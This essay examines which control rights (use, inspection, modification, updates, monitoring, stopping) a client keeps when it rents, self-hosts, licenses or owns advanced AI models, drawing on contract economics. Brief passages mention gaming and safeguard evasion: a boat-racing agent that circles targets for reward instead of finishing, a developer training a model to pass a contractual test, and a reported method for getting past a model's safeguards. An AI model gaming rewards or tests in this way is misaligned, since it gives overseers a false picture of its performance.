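# Control Rights When Advanced AI Is Bought by Contract Instead of Built In-House

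## What is there to control in an AI system, and who can hold that control?

A government or company that wants an advanced AI system or a robot can buy it from a developer by contract, or own the laboratories, computing clusters and factories that make such systems. Both routes may lead to the same software doing the same job, but they leave different people in charge of what the system may do, when it changes and whether it keeps running. A control right is the power to make one of these decisions.

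In 2025, the UK's Government Digital Service, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), prepared a chatbot to let people ask questions in their own words, such as how to apply for a tax reference number. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the project's public record from October 2025, software searches roughly 100,000 pages of official guidance for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. DSIT rents the model, Claude Sonnet 4, which is made by the American company Anthropic and runs on the computers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company. The GOV.UK team chose the pages, built the surrounding software and tested the answers, but it did no training of its own.

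The model might refuse a question the ministry wants answered, or a new version might answer differently from the old one. A change of version would affect several steps at once, because the team uses the same model to sort incoming questions, write the answers and check them. A model can also be withdrawn, as this one was. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 15 June 2026 as the date the company retired this version on the platforms it operates itself. AWS offered the version for four more months, but according to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4*, it reached the end of its life there on 14 October 2026, and requests to it now fail. The public trial of the chatbot was to last only four weeks, with at most 2,000 people, and the team may well have moved to another model in time, but it could not have kept this one available on AWS on its own.

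Three parties could have decided otherwise, each at a different point in a model's life. Anthropic could have trained the model to answer the question. AWS could have picked a later date. At the start, the ministry could have chosen a model it could keep.

### From training to retirement

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn one text into another. The developer starts with random numbers, feeds the program enormous amounts of text, and has it guess each next word fragment. After every batch, the developer adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the guesses. Further training on examples of good and bad answers makes the model behave like an assistant and decline certain requests. Developers change this behavior mostly through more training, because no specific line of code controls it. The finished weights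 are a set of files, and anyone with a usable copy and the necessary hardware can run the model.

Before release, the developer tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and clients run their own tests. For example, the GOV.UK team had the government's AI Security Institute try to push the chatbot outside its intended use. The testers found it resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee every such attempt would fail.

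To deploy a model, someone loads the weights onto specialised chips, known as accelerators, and connects them to users, usually through other software. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes two products that Anthropic made from one model in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got Claude Fable 5, the same model behind classifiers, small filtering programs that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. So a refusal may come from the weights or from a filter in front of them, and a client that wants to remove it has to know which. A developer can likewise update a product by releasing new weights under a new name or by changing only the filter.

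Anthropic retires models in stages, from "active" through "legacy" and "deprecated" to "retired", and gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Hosts such as AWS set their own dates. In *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, its policy for older models, AWS promises at least twelve months between launch and removal. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models, so it could restore a model that clients can no longer use.

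### The parties

The *client* is the government body or company that obtains a system for its own use. The *developer* trains the model, and the *host* runs the computers on which the model operates. One company can have two of these roles, as Anthropic does when it sells access to Claude from its own platform. The roles are separate for the assistant that the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers jobseekers. According to DWP's *Work Hub privacy policy*, Anthropic's models run on AWS "within DWP-controlled accounts". Controlling the accounts lets DWP decide who can access its data, but AWS still runs the machines and chooses which models to offer on them.

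Sometimes an *integrator*, a contractor that builds the developer's model into a larger product and sells it to the client, comes between the developer and the client. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, give the example of Palantir, a data-analysis company that partnered with Anthropic in late 2024 to bring Claude to US intelligence and defence bodies on AWS machines. An agency that uses Claude this way depends on Palantir, Anthropic and AWS.

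The developer's home government can also restrict access to a model, even though it signs none of these contracts. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* describes the alarm in Britain, where Baroness Kidron asked the government in the House of Lords whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical vulnerability. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, had warned in January that US law also binds American cloud companies, including for data they store in the UK. A British ministry that rents an American model on an American cloud is therefore exposed to US government action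 through both the model and the cloud.

### Nine control rights

Wei and Shu list six things that an armed force should control itself when it works with a supplier's model: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models, when versions change, what the system refuses, what it logs, and who gives final approval. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments. Because it treats the supplier's model as a part that the client can swap for another, it barely covers the weights or the developer's own plans. A list that also covers these has nine control rights.

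To *decide uses* is to choose which tasks the system may do, and for whom. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) clashed over this right in early 2026, when the company refused to give up two exceptions, for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that on 27 February the President ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's systems.

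To *inspect* a system is to examine and test it oneself. Britain's AI Security Institute inspects unreleased models, but it relies on voluntary agreements with the developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites a September 2026 letter in which the institute reported that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, a later Anthropic model.

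The right to *modify* covers changes to the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on the client's own examples. Hosts can prevent this. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle* policy for models that join its service from 7 September 2026, clients cannot start new fine-tuning once AWS has scheduled a model for retirement. A client that can *copy and move* the weights is not bound by such schedules. *Thomson* (2026) describes an organisation that runs GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on infrastructure that it manages, and reports a saving of 19.7% compared with outside providers.

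To *decide on updates* is to choose when a new version replaces the old one, and whether to go back. The GOV.UK team specified a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4. Engineers call this pinning, and it protects a service from silent changes for as long as the host keeps the pinned version. To *monitor* is to see what goes into the system and what comes out. The GOV.UK team stores questions and answers for twelve months and can read them, but developers and hosts may also want this data. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) reports that Palantir advises organisations to insist on "zero data retention", which means the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after processing a request.

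The right to stop a system is separate from the right to keep it running, and a client can easily have only one of them. The GOV.UK team planned to switch off public access at the end of its trial and needed nobody's consent to do so. Keeping a service running against someone else's wishes is harder. Das and Aryan (2026), in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, report that the June suspension disrupted Indian developers, cybersecurity firms and other companies that had begun to build products on the two models. A senior Indian official told Das and Aryan that the government would take the matter up through diplomatic channels, which suggests that the companies could do little by themselves.

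The last right is to *direct the developer's work*, meaning to have a say in what it builds next. In December 2026 the UK awarded the first contracts of a £180 million programme under which British companies develop technology for particular public needs. One winner, Arondite, is to help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems. Another, Doubleword, is to make the computing behind the state's AI cheaper. The companies keep the intellectual property, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, so the state directs the work without owning the results.

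### A right on paper and the means to use it

A client may get a control right from a contract, a licence or a statute. A contract can divide tasks, information and liability between the parties, but it cannot override the role that the EU's AI Act assigns to each of them on the facts (*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, 2026). Besides the legal right, the client needs the machines, access and skill to carry out its decision.

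The June suspension contains an example of each without the other. The Commerce Department claimed the authority to shut out foreign nationals. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so nobody was able to carry out the order as written, and the only stop within reach was a stop for everyone. The government's stated reason was a demonstrated method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anyone who knew the method could obtain answers that Anthropic had decided to withhold, an ability with no right behind it. (Anthropic maintained that the bypass was narrow and already known.)

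Clients run into the same gap when they take over a model with public weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running it on linked systems of 64 or more accelerators. A ministry without such a cluster can download the files but can't run the model unless it goes back to renting from a cloud company.

Perez offers some evidence on whether authority or technical means tends to be missing. He had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and in about 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could in principle have stopped it, the main obstacle was a lack of authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and a lack of technical means for physical harms and for agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps. The percentages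 deserve some caution because language models did the coding, but the split is plausible. An agent working across several networks may have no single off switch, while a faulty benefits algorithm can be switched off, but perhaps no official has the authority to do it.

Control can fail even when people have both the authority and the means to stop a system. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Everyone present was allowed to press the marked stop button, which was within reach. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) draw a distinction that fits this case. Technical control is whether people can in fact monitor, constrain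 or stop a system. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. For a ministry, this means that a stop clause in a contract needs a named official who knows about it and is on duty when it is needed.

### From purchase to ownership

How many of the nine rights a client holds depends primarily on how it obtains the system. The main arrangements range from plain purchase to full ownership. Under *hosted access*, the client buys the use of a model that runs on servers the developer or a cloud company controls, as both British ministries did. In a *client-hosted deployment*, the developer's closed model runs in the client's own or dedicated computing environment. With *held weights*, the client has a copy of the model, either under a licence or because the weights are public. For a *commissioned model*, the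 client pays a developer to train or adapt a model to order, and the contract determines who owns the result. *Own production* means the client owns the laboratories, computing clusters or factories that make the system, whoever staffs them.

A client's legal position generally improves along this range, partly because ownership carries what economists call residual control rights, the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Its practical position may not improve at the same rate. *Project Greenhouse* notes that a client of an outside provider is exposed to changes in price, terms of service, permitted uses and access. Having a copy of the weights removes much of that exposure for that model. But *Project Greenhouse* also warns that weights alone may not give an organisation the control it wants. One reason is that an organisation with a copy can run it for as long as its hardware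 lasts, but still depends on someone else to train the next model.

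## Why does ownership matter if a contract can cover the same ground?

Ownership matters because real contracts fall far short of covering everything, and the owner normally decides whatever they leave open. If a contract could cover everything, a ministry that feared losing its chatbot's model could forbid the developer to withdraw it, add clauses on refusals, new versions and prices, and end up with every right an owner has. Buying the developer would then gain it nothing. Hart (2016), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his Nobel lecture in economics, recalls that he and Sanford Grossman began with much the same question in the summer of 1983, when they asked why one firm would ever buy another if it could do business with it through a contract. Their answer starts from the gaps that real contracts leave.

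### What contracts leave open

A complete contract would specify what each side must do, and what it receives, in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons people rarely write one. Nobody foresees everything, and long contracts are expensive to draft and enforce. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas for delivery next Tuesday leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

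Careful drafting cannot close other gaps, because a court could not check whether a party had kept its promise. Staff at a ministry may notice that a new version of a model answers tax questions more vaguely, and the developer may privately agree, but a judge would have little to measure in a clause requiring answers "as helpful as before". If the ministry wrote a test score into the contract instead, the developer might train the model for the test. Schools face the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite 1991 work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that it can be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test results, because such rewards draw effort away from whatever the tests miss.

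Parties leave some gaps in a contract deliberately. If they expect to know more later, they may prefer to renegotiate then or leave the matter to a court. A party may also keep quiet about a risk because raising it would reveal private information. For example, a developer that already plans to retire a model has little reason to bring up retirement dates.

### Hold-up

Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could buy everything they need on the market. He answered that using the market has costs, such as those of finding a supplier and negotiating each deal, which a manager avoids by giving instructions to staff. Oliver Williamson later stressed one such cost, the hold-up problem, which Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) summarises. It arises when an investment loses most of its value outside one business relationship. For example, if a ministry redesigns its casework around one developer's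 model, the developer can then demand a higher price. A ministry that foresees this may decide not to redesign anything. Inside a single firm, nobody has to negotiate that price. Williamson was vaguer about the drawbacks of merging, which he attributed to bureaucracy.

In 1986, Grossman and Hart explained the benefits and drawbacks of ownership with one mechanism. They identified ownership with the residual right of control, which ProMarket, a University of Chicago website, describes as the right to dispose of an asset in every situation the contract does not cover. If firm A buys firm B, A's owner gains this right over B's assets and B's former owner loses it. This makes the buyer safer from hold-up and the seller, who may still run B, more exposed to it. Hart concludes that residual control rights, like any other good, have a best allocation, and that sometimes one owner should hold them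 all and sometimes several should share them.

In a simple example, a developer and a ministry share one AI model. The developer can tailor the model to the ministry's casework, and the ministry can reorganise its work around the model. Each investment costs £5 million and adds £8 million in value if the two later cooperate, so both are worth making. No contract can describe either investment well enough to enforce it, so the two bargain over the gains after they have spent the money.

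Whoever owns the model could get 4 of its own gain of 8 without the other's help. A developer that owns it could sell the tailored version elsewhere, and a ministry that owns it could keep using it in its reorganised offices without the developer's support. The other party could get nothing alone. The two split equally whatever cooperation adds. The owner therefore expects 4 + (8 − 4)/2 = 6, which is more than 5, so it invests. The other party expects 8/2 = 4, so it does not.

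| Owner of the model | Developer expects from tailoring | Ministry expects from reorganising | Investment lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 6 | 4 | Reorganising | 3 |
| Ministry | 4 | 6 | Tailoring | 3 |

If both sides invested, the net gain would be 6. Ownership determines which worthwhile investment is lost, and a payment at signing can't prevent that loss because it doesn't change what either side can expect to gain from investing afterwards.

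With these numbers, the total is the same whoever owns the model, but small changes would make one owner better than the other. If reorganising added 9, the ministry would still not invest without ownership, because it would expect only 4.5. It should therefore own the model, for a net gain of 4. If reorganising added 12, the ministry would expect 6 without ownership and would invest anyway. The developer should then own the model, because only its investment depends on ownership. To decide who should own the model, a client therefore has to ask which side would not invest without ownership, rather than which side contributes more.

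The result departs from the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely reach the efficient outcome whoever owns what. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) points out that for ownership not to matter, the parties would also have to contract in advance over the investments themselves, which is seldom realistic. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the theory on this point. If the ministry and the developer can foresee the 5 and the 8, they could in principle sign a contract under which each later reports what has happened, with penalties that make honest reporting the better choice, and do as well as with a complete contract. According to an article on VoxEU, a policy website for economists, this argument changed Hart's research so much that nearly all his recent work ignores residual control rights. Such reporting schemes are rare in practice, however,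 so the objection casts more doubt on the explanation for gaps in contracts than on their existence.

Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990 by separating human assets from non-human ones. An owner can shut people out of a building or a computing cluster but can't own their skills. *The Nobel Prize* (2025), an account of Hart's career, concludes that a firm without significant non-human assets may be rather flimsy. A government that bought an AI laboratory would get valuable chips and weights, but the researchers could resign the next day.

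### Contractors, officials and quality

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) applies the theory to a state that can either employ people to run a service or hire a contractor. A prison manager, for example, can put effort into two things that the contract does not cover. Cutting costs saves an amount *c* but lowers quality by *b*, and improving quality is worth *β* after its costs. Either change needs the consent of whoever owns the prison, and the two sides share the gains from later bargaining equally.

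A contractor who owns the prison can cut costs without asking. He keeps the whole saving while the government bears the loss of quality, so he cuts too much. If he has an idea for better quality, he has to persuade the government to pay for it and gets only half its value, so he puts too little effort into such ideas. A public employee needs consent for both kinds of change. This makes him consider the damage to quality, but he too gets at most half of any gain, and less if the government can replace him and keep his idea. In the table, *λ* is the share of an idea's value that the government cannot obtain without him, and a dash after a letter (*c*′) means the gain or loss from one more unit of effort, which costs 1.

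| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c*′ − *b*′ = 1 | *β*′ = 1 |
| Contractor owns | *c*′ = 1 (too much) | *β*′/2 = 1 (too little) |
| Government owns | *λ*(*c*′ − *b*′)/2 = 1 (too little) | *λβ*′/2 = 1 (usually less still) |

Contracting out is therefore always cheaper, but quality may be higher or lower. The case for keeping a service in-house is strongest where cost cuts do great harm and new ideas matter little.

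Prisons roughly fit this description. Private prisons in the United States cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner, mostly because they pay guards less. The industry's accreditation body had 463 standards for adult prisons, but they barely covered the quality of guards or the use of force. In Tennessee, a private prison recorded 214 injuries over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two comparable state prisons. The state's evaluators thought different reporting practices might explain the gap, and Hart and colleagues admit that nobody had systematic evidence.

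"The Proper Scope of Government" (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) favours contractors for weapons, because a buyer can test a weapon against a specification and innovation matters a great deal. It favours officials for foreign policy, because a government often changes its mind about other countries and a private contractor could charge for every change. An advanced AI model's speed, hours of service and scores on agreed tests can be specified and checked, much like a weapon's performance. Its behaviour in untested situations is closer to foreign policy. A developer that hosts the model might, for instance, save money by using less computing on hard questions, and the client would notice the loss of quality but be unable to prove it. On this theory, a client should usually buy, because private developers innovate so much, but should consider owning the system where it can't say in advance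 what it will want from it.

The same paper notes that a government can dismiss a general on suspicion, but with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late. Similarly, the client of a hosted model can stop using it on suspicion but can't dismiss the developer's engineers. The paper also notes that the right to operate an asset may matter more than the title to it. If a state owns a prison but sells a company the right to run it for some years, the company has the residual control rights during that time. A ministry that owns a computing cluster and hires a company to run it may therefore hold less control than its ownership suggests.

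The paper's main results concern cost and quality under an honest government. Corrupt politicians tend to sell too much, because they can take bribes in return for a low price, while politicians who reward supporters with public jobs tend to sell too little. Williamson (1999), in *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, gives a reason for public staff that has little to do with cost. He asks why states rely so heavily on bureaucracies that everybody considers inefficient, and finds that they suit certain "sovereign" tasks that require probity, meaning loyalty and upright conduct. His main example is foreign affairs. Mahoney, a scholar of business organisation, quotes his argument that strong market incentives would put the fidelity of the system at risk. An official with a fixed salary, a clear superior and a career in the service has less to gain from bending an instruction. A language model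 has no career, so if Williamson's point carries over, it applies to the company that trains and updates the model for a foreign ministry or an intelligence service.

### What American cities do

If these theories are right, governments should keep in-house the services that they can't easily specify. Levin and Tadelis tested this in *Contracting for Government Services* (working paper 2007, journal article 2010), using surveys from 1997 and 2002 in which 1,043 US cities reported how they provided a long list of services. In 60% of cases the cities used only their own employees, in 20% they used private contractors at least in part, and in 12% they paid another public agency. Levin and Tadelis then had 23 city managers rate thirty of the services on how hard it is to measure quality, how unpredictable the work is, and how hard it would be to replace a contractor. They combined the ratings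 into a single index of contracting difficulty.

A service that was one standard deviation harder to contract for was about eight percentage points less likely to go to a private firm, a relative drop of about 40%. Police work was the hardest to contract for, and nearly 90% of cities used their own employees for it. Vehicle towing was among the easiest, and over 80% of the cities that provided it hired private firms. Cities also contracted less where managers thought residents were sensitive to quality. Legal services are an exception that may be useful for AI. They are hard to specify, but cities often buy them anyway and pay lawyers for their time instead of their results.

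City size also mattered. In cities of more than 50,000 people, the same increase in difficulty lowered private contracting by 13.7 points, compared with 7.6 in the smallest cities. Small cities often lack the scale to do a job themselves, and when a service was hard to contract for, they turned mostly to other public agencies. Most governments have a similar problem of scale with AI. Few could train a leading model alone, and sharing one with other states may be a more realistic alternative to buying.

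The study supports the general idea better than any particular version of it. The managers' three ratings were so closely correlated that Levin and Tadelis could not separate the effect of fearing hold-up from the effect of trouble measuring quality. They also had no data on the quality of the services, so the cities' choices may have been wrong. Cities that contracted out 10% more of their services spent about 3% less per resident, but other differences between the cities could explain this.

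Other evidence is mixed. In *Outsourcing Public Services* (2019), Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson reviewed recent studies and found that outsourcing had rather favourable results for cost and quality where contracting problems were not severe, as the theory predicts. But they also note that researchers have struggled to find general reasons why governments outsource. Dagdeviren and Robertson applied Williamson's theory to water and sanitation and found very little support for it, in the past or today.

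### Applying the theory to AI

A client that obtains an AI system has to deal with what is in effect a second incomplete contract, created by how the system was trained. In a common form of training, developers score a system's behaviour with a reward function and adjust the system to score higher. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. The system instead learned to circle a cluster of targets for points and never finished the course.

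Ownership matters because it determines who fills the gaps that a contract leaves. A worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes will still walk around a vase in her way, because she knows that courts, employers and colleagues would hold her responsible for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way of consulting the laws and customs that fill such gaps for people. Their paper predates today's assistants, which pick up a good deal of common sense from text, but the developer still chooses which norms further training reinforces. A client that takes ownership of the model gains the right to make that choice, but it still has to work out which norms to choose, and it inherits every gap the developer left in the model's training.

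Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's way in practice. A subordinate has less reason to find things out when a superior has both the right and the information to overrule their proposals, so the superior sometimes does better by staying uninformed. Likewise, a developer might stop bringing ideas to a client that reviews its every decision, though for systems that can do serious harm, the review seems worth that loss.

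Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should hold residual control when an AI agent works inside a user's online account, for example to compare products or make a booking. The user is allowed to do these things by hand, but the platform may want to ban the agent. If the platform decides, it can shut the agent out after the user and the agent's developer have adapted to the platform, and because they fear this, they both invest too little. If the user decides, the risk of hold-up is smaller, but the developer spends too little on safety because it does not bear all the harm the agent may do to the platform or to third parties.

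Zhang and Xu propose to make control conditional. An agent that meets checkable standards, including the user's authorisation, audit records and data protection, would have a right of access, and the platform could still exclude any other agent. In their simulations this reduces the losses that arise under both simpler rules, but they chose the numbers themselves and offer the simulations only as illustrations. The proposal matters to a client because it shows that law can move residual control without a sale. For example, a procurement rule could protect a client's access to a hosted model for as long as the client met agreed security conditions.

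### How a model differs from a factory

Only one owner at a time can decide what a factory makes, but a client and a developer can each hold a copy of a model's weights. Suppose that in the worked example each side has a copy and could realise 4 of its gain alone. Each then expects 6, which exceeds the cost of 5, so both invest. But this depends on the copy being useful by itself. A party that could realise *x* alone expects *x* + (8 − *x*)/2, or 4 + *x*/2, which exceeds 5 only if *x* is above 2. A ministry without accelerators or engineers may well fall short of this even with a perfect copy. The developer may also lose part of its own 4 if the client's copy leaks and competes with its product. Computing clusters and research teams cannot be copied, so the original trade-off still applies to them.

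A rival supplier can protect the client in the same way. If the reorganised ministry could switch to another developer's model and still realise 4, it would expect 6 without owning anything. Investing in things that work with any model, such as test questions and well-kept data, is therefore safer than fine-tuning a particular one.

Models also age much faster than factories. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, the model behind the GOV.UK chatbot, little more than a year after releasing it. A copy would still run, but it would lose value as better models appeared, and once the client alone could get only 2 from it, having the copy would no longer justify the client's investment. Lasting protection would require a claim on the next model, and therefore on the clusters and people that produce it. But ageing also limits hold-up, because a developer can overcharge a client that depends on an old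 model only until the client has a good reason to replace it anyway.

The theory assumes fixed rules, but a state can change them after signing a contract. The US government did this to Anthropic twice in 2026, in February during the company's dispute with the Pentagon and again in June. Such powers may look to a government client like a cheaper substitute for owning and running a laboratory, but developers can anticipate their use. Suppose the developer owns the model and believes the state will take away the 4 it could realise alone with probability *p*. It can then expect only 4(1 − *p*) on average, and if it considers only that average, tailoring the model is worthwhile only while *p* is below one half. A state that overrides its suppliers often enough will find fewer of them willing to adapt their models to its needs, and may have to make more of its AI itself.

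## What can the client see, change and stop under each way of buying?

The main choice for a client that buys its AI instead of building it is where the model's weights are hosted. Whoever runs the weights can record inputs and outputs, add filters, replace the model with a newer version or switch it off. A contract can forbid a host from doing some of this, but moving the weights off the host's servers removes its ability to do so.

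### Hosted access

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* names Amazon and Google as the cloud companies that host Claude. A client that buys through either must follow that company's policies as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic takes no responsibility for these platforms and warns that changes to them may affect the client's service.

Anthropic normally cannot see a client's prompts or the model's answers on Amazon's or Google's platform. The exception is any model that Anthropic designates a "Covered Model". Anthropic may keep and review what clients send to such a model and what they get back, even through a cloud platform, and this right overrides any earlier promise to retain nothing. A client that has negotiated zero data retention, as Palantir advises, therefore has that protection only for models Anthropic has not designated, and the terms set no test for which models it may designate.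 Anthropic probably wants this right because it cannot spot someone misusing a dangerous model without seeing the requests. But a ministry with confidential casework may have to choose between keeping the protection of its privacy clause and using a newer model.

The developer also runs the filters. A client can add its own to make the service stricter, but it can't remove the developer's. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids clients to bypass its safety measures, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) gives them a financial reason not to. OpenAI promises to cover clients against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but not if the client disabled or ignored a filter, altered the output, or combined it with another supplier's product. Many public services run a model's answers through other suppliers' software, so they may have less cover than their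 buyers assume.

Clients can choose among the available versions and pin one, as the GOV.UK team did, but the developer and the host decide which versions stay available. Clients have similarly limited control over retraining. Anthropic says it "may offer" fine-tuning and treats the training examples as the client's content, but these terms do not entitle the client to a copy of the resulting model.

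A client can end the service by no longer sending requests. Anthropic can suspend access for several reasons, including a supplier cutting off something Anthropic needs to provide the service. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic accepts no liability for the client's losses from a suspension.

### Client-hosted deployment

A client that has a closed model running in its own or a dedicated environment, as US national security agencies did with Anthropic's Claude Gov, can usually control the network, keep the logs and decide who gets access. Its legal rights may expand much less. The closest comparison here is OpenAI's terms for software that clients install on their own machines, although these cover components that connect to OpenAI's services and do not mention model weights. The client may copy and run the software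 but not modify it, may use it only with those services, and must delete every copy when the agreement ends. Under similar terms, a client would have to give up a closed model when the agreement ended, even if the model ran on the client's premises.

Apple has negotiated much more than this from Google. In January 2026 the companies announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026), but they did not publish the terms. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites an earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year, and heise online's *Siri 2.0* cites a Financial Times report that the companies structured the deal as a cloud computing contract. In November the full value was still secret. The $5 billion figure often given in the press was one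 analyst's estimate, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026).

The Information reports that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and may adapt it or use it to produce smaller models. The report relies on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. If the report is right, Apple has the most important technical freedoms of an owner, at least while the agreement lasts, even though Google still owns Gemini.

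But Apple's most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia accelerators in Google's data centres, so Apple needed a way to stop Google from reading its users' requests. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how this works. Apple first approves each piece of server software with a cryptographic signature. The server's hardware then produces a signed record of the software the server has loaded, and an iPhone sends a request only if that record matches software Apple has approved. If a Google engineer changed the software to copy users' requests, the record would no longer match and iPhones would not send requests to that server. For components that could leak data, Apple requires evidence from at least two independent vendors, so that one compromised chip maker could not fake the check. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware it uses.

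This design protects two of Apple's control rights on machines that Google owns. Apple decides which version runs, and Google can't monitor what passes through it. Most of the evidence comes from Apple, which promises to publish the software so that outside researchers can check its claims. Apple was still phasing in some of the protections during the summer of 2026. Signing the software doesn't prevent Google from switching the machines off, so a ministry that copied the design would gain privacy and control over updates but would need another way to protect its supply.

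### Held weights

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that a government might prefer models with public weights mainly because it can keep them running without the developer's consent. A developer cannot withdraw such a model by changing its policy, and the model survives if the developer goes bankrupt. The paper concludes that although public weights look like a loss of control, they may give a state more control than any closed product. This argument is sound for the copy the state already has, but much weaker for the model it will want two years later.

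How much a client may do with its copy depends on the licence. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short, standard software licence. It lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material, provided they pass on the copyright notice. It has no end date and restricts no use, but it disclaims every warranty, so a client whose model fails has no warranty claim. Meta's licence for Llama 3, another family of models with public weights, leaves the developer with more control. A company whose products had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission. Meta also forbids certain uses, and a client that breaks the terms can lose its licence and must then delete the model. A defence ministry that takes "open" to mean "unrestricted" could therefore breach the licence as soon as it starts using the model.

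A client that runs its own copy of a model sees the prompts and outputs, chooses the filters and can refuse any new version. It can also retrain the model. DeepSeek's R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, and in February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version trained to answer questions about them. No client of a hosted model could have done this against the developer's wishes. But a client can stop only its own copies, so if it finds a dangerous flaw in a public model, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

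The hardware remains a serious obstacle. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them to produce each word fragment. This reduces computing but saves hardly any memory, because the next fragment may use different weights, so all of them must be readily accessible. At one byte per weight, the files alone take up about 670 gigabytes, far more than a single accelerator can hold.

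A client that holds the weights also lacks most of what went into making them. DeepSeek published technical reports but not its training data, so a client can't search that data for errors, planted falsehoods or questions the client later used to test the model. The reports describe the training method, but a client would still have to do much more work to turn that description into a working process. The weights file also contains no explanation of the model's behavior, so if the model starts giving strange answers, the people most likely to know why work for the developer.

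Having the weights also does not give the client a newer model. DeepSeek reported a training cost of under $6 million, but says this excludes earlier research and failed experiments, so a medium-sized ministry that could afford that sum might still be unable to develop a successor. An old model also lacks information about events after its training data ends. A client can supply newer facts by searching its own documents, as the GOV.UK chatbot does, but that will not improve the model's reasoning.

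### How good are the models a client can hold?

Control over a weaker model may be worth less than limited access to a stronger one. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* claims that models with public weights have caught up with the best closed ones, which would remove this trade-off. Its main evidence is that R1 matched or beat o1, a closed OpenAI model released about a month earlier, and that Llama 3 (2024) matched GPT-4 (2023) in most practical applications. These comparisons show public models matching particular closed models after a few weeks to more than a year. They can't establish that the gap had closed by March 2026, when the paper appeared, because OpenAI had already replaced o1 and GPT-4 with better models.

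Apple's decision is evidence against this. Apple could have downloaded a public model for free, and it had its own models and plenty of engineers, but it chose Google's technology. The companies said that, after careful evaluation, Apple had found it to be the "most capable foundation" for its products. This is one buyer's judgement, and Apple may also have wanted Google's engineers, its cloud or a supplier it could sue. Still, Apple probably wouldn't pay a reported $1 billion a year if a free model had served its purposes just as well.

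The size of the gap also depends on the job. A chatbot that summarises official guidance may work equally well with either kind of model, while a team defending a power grid against hackers may need the strongest model available. In the worked example from the economics of ownership, the ministry's investment paid off if it could realise more than 2 of the 8 by itself. A public model that does a third of the job well could meet that threshold. The ministry can find out by putting its own test questions to both models, and it will learn more that way than from a general ranking.

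A client should also compare the public model with the closed models it can get. During the June 2026 suspension, an Indian company that had built a product on Fable 5 had to compare public models with weaker closed ones.

### Why a retrained model stays tied to its base

Fine-tuning gives the client a say in how a model behaves, but often makes it more dependent on the developer. This follows from how a common, inexpensive method works. One layer of a model may contain a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. Retraining all of them is expensive, so engineers leave *W* alone and train two much narrower tables, *B* with 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows. The model then uses

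*W* + *BA*

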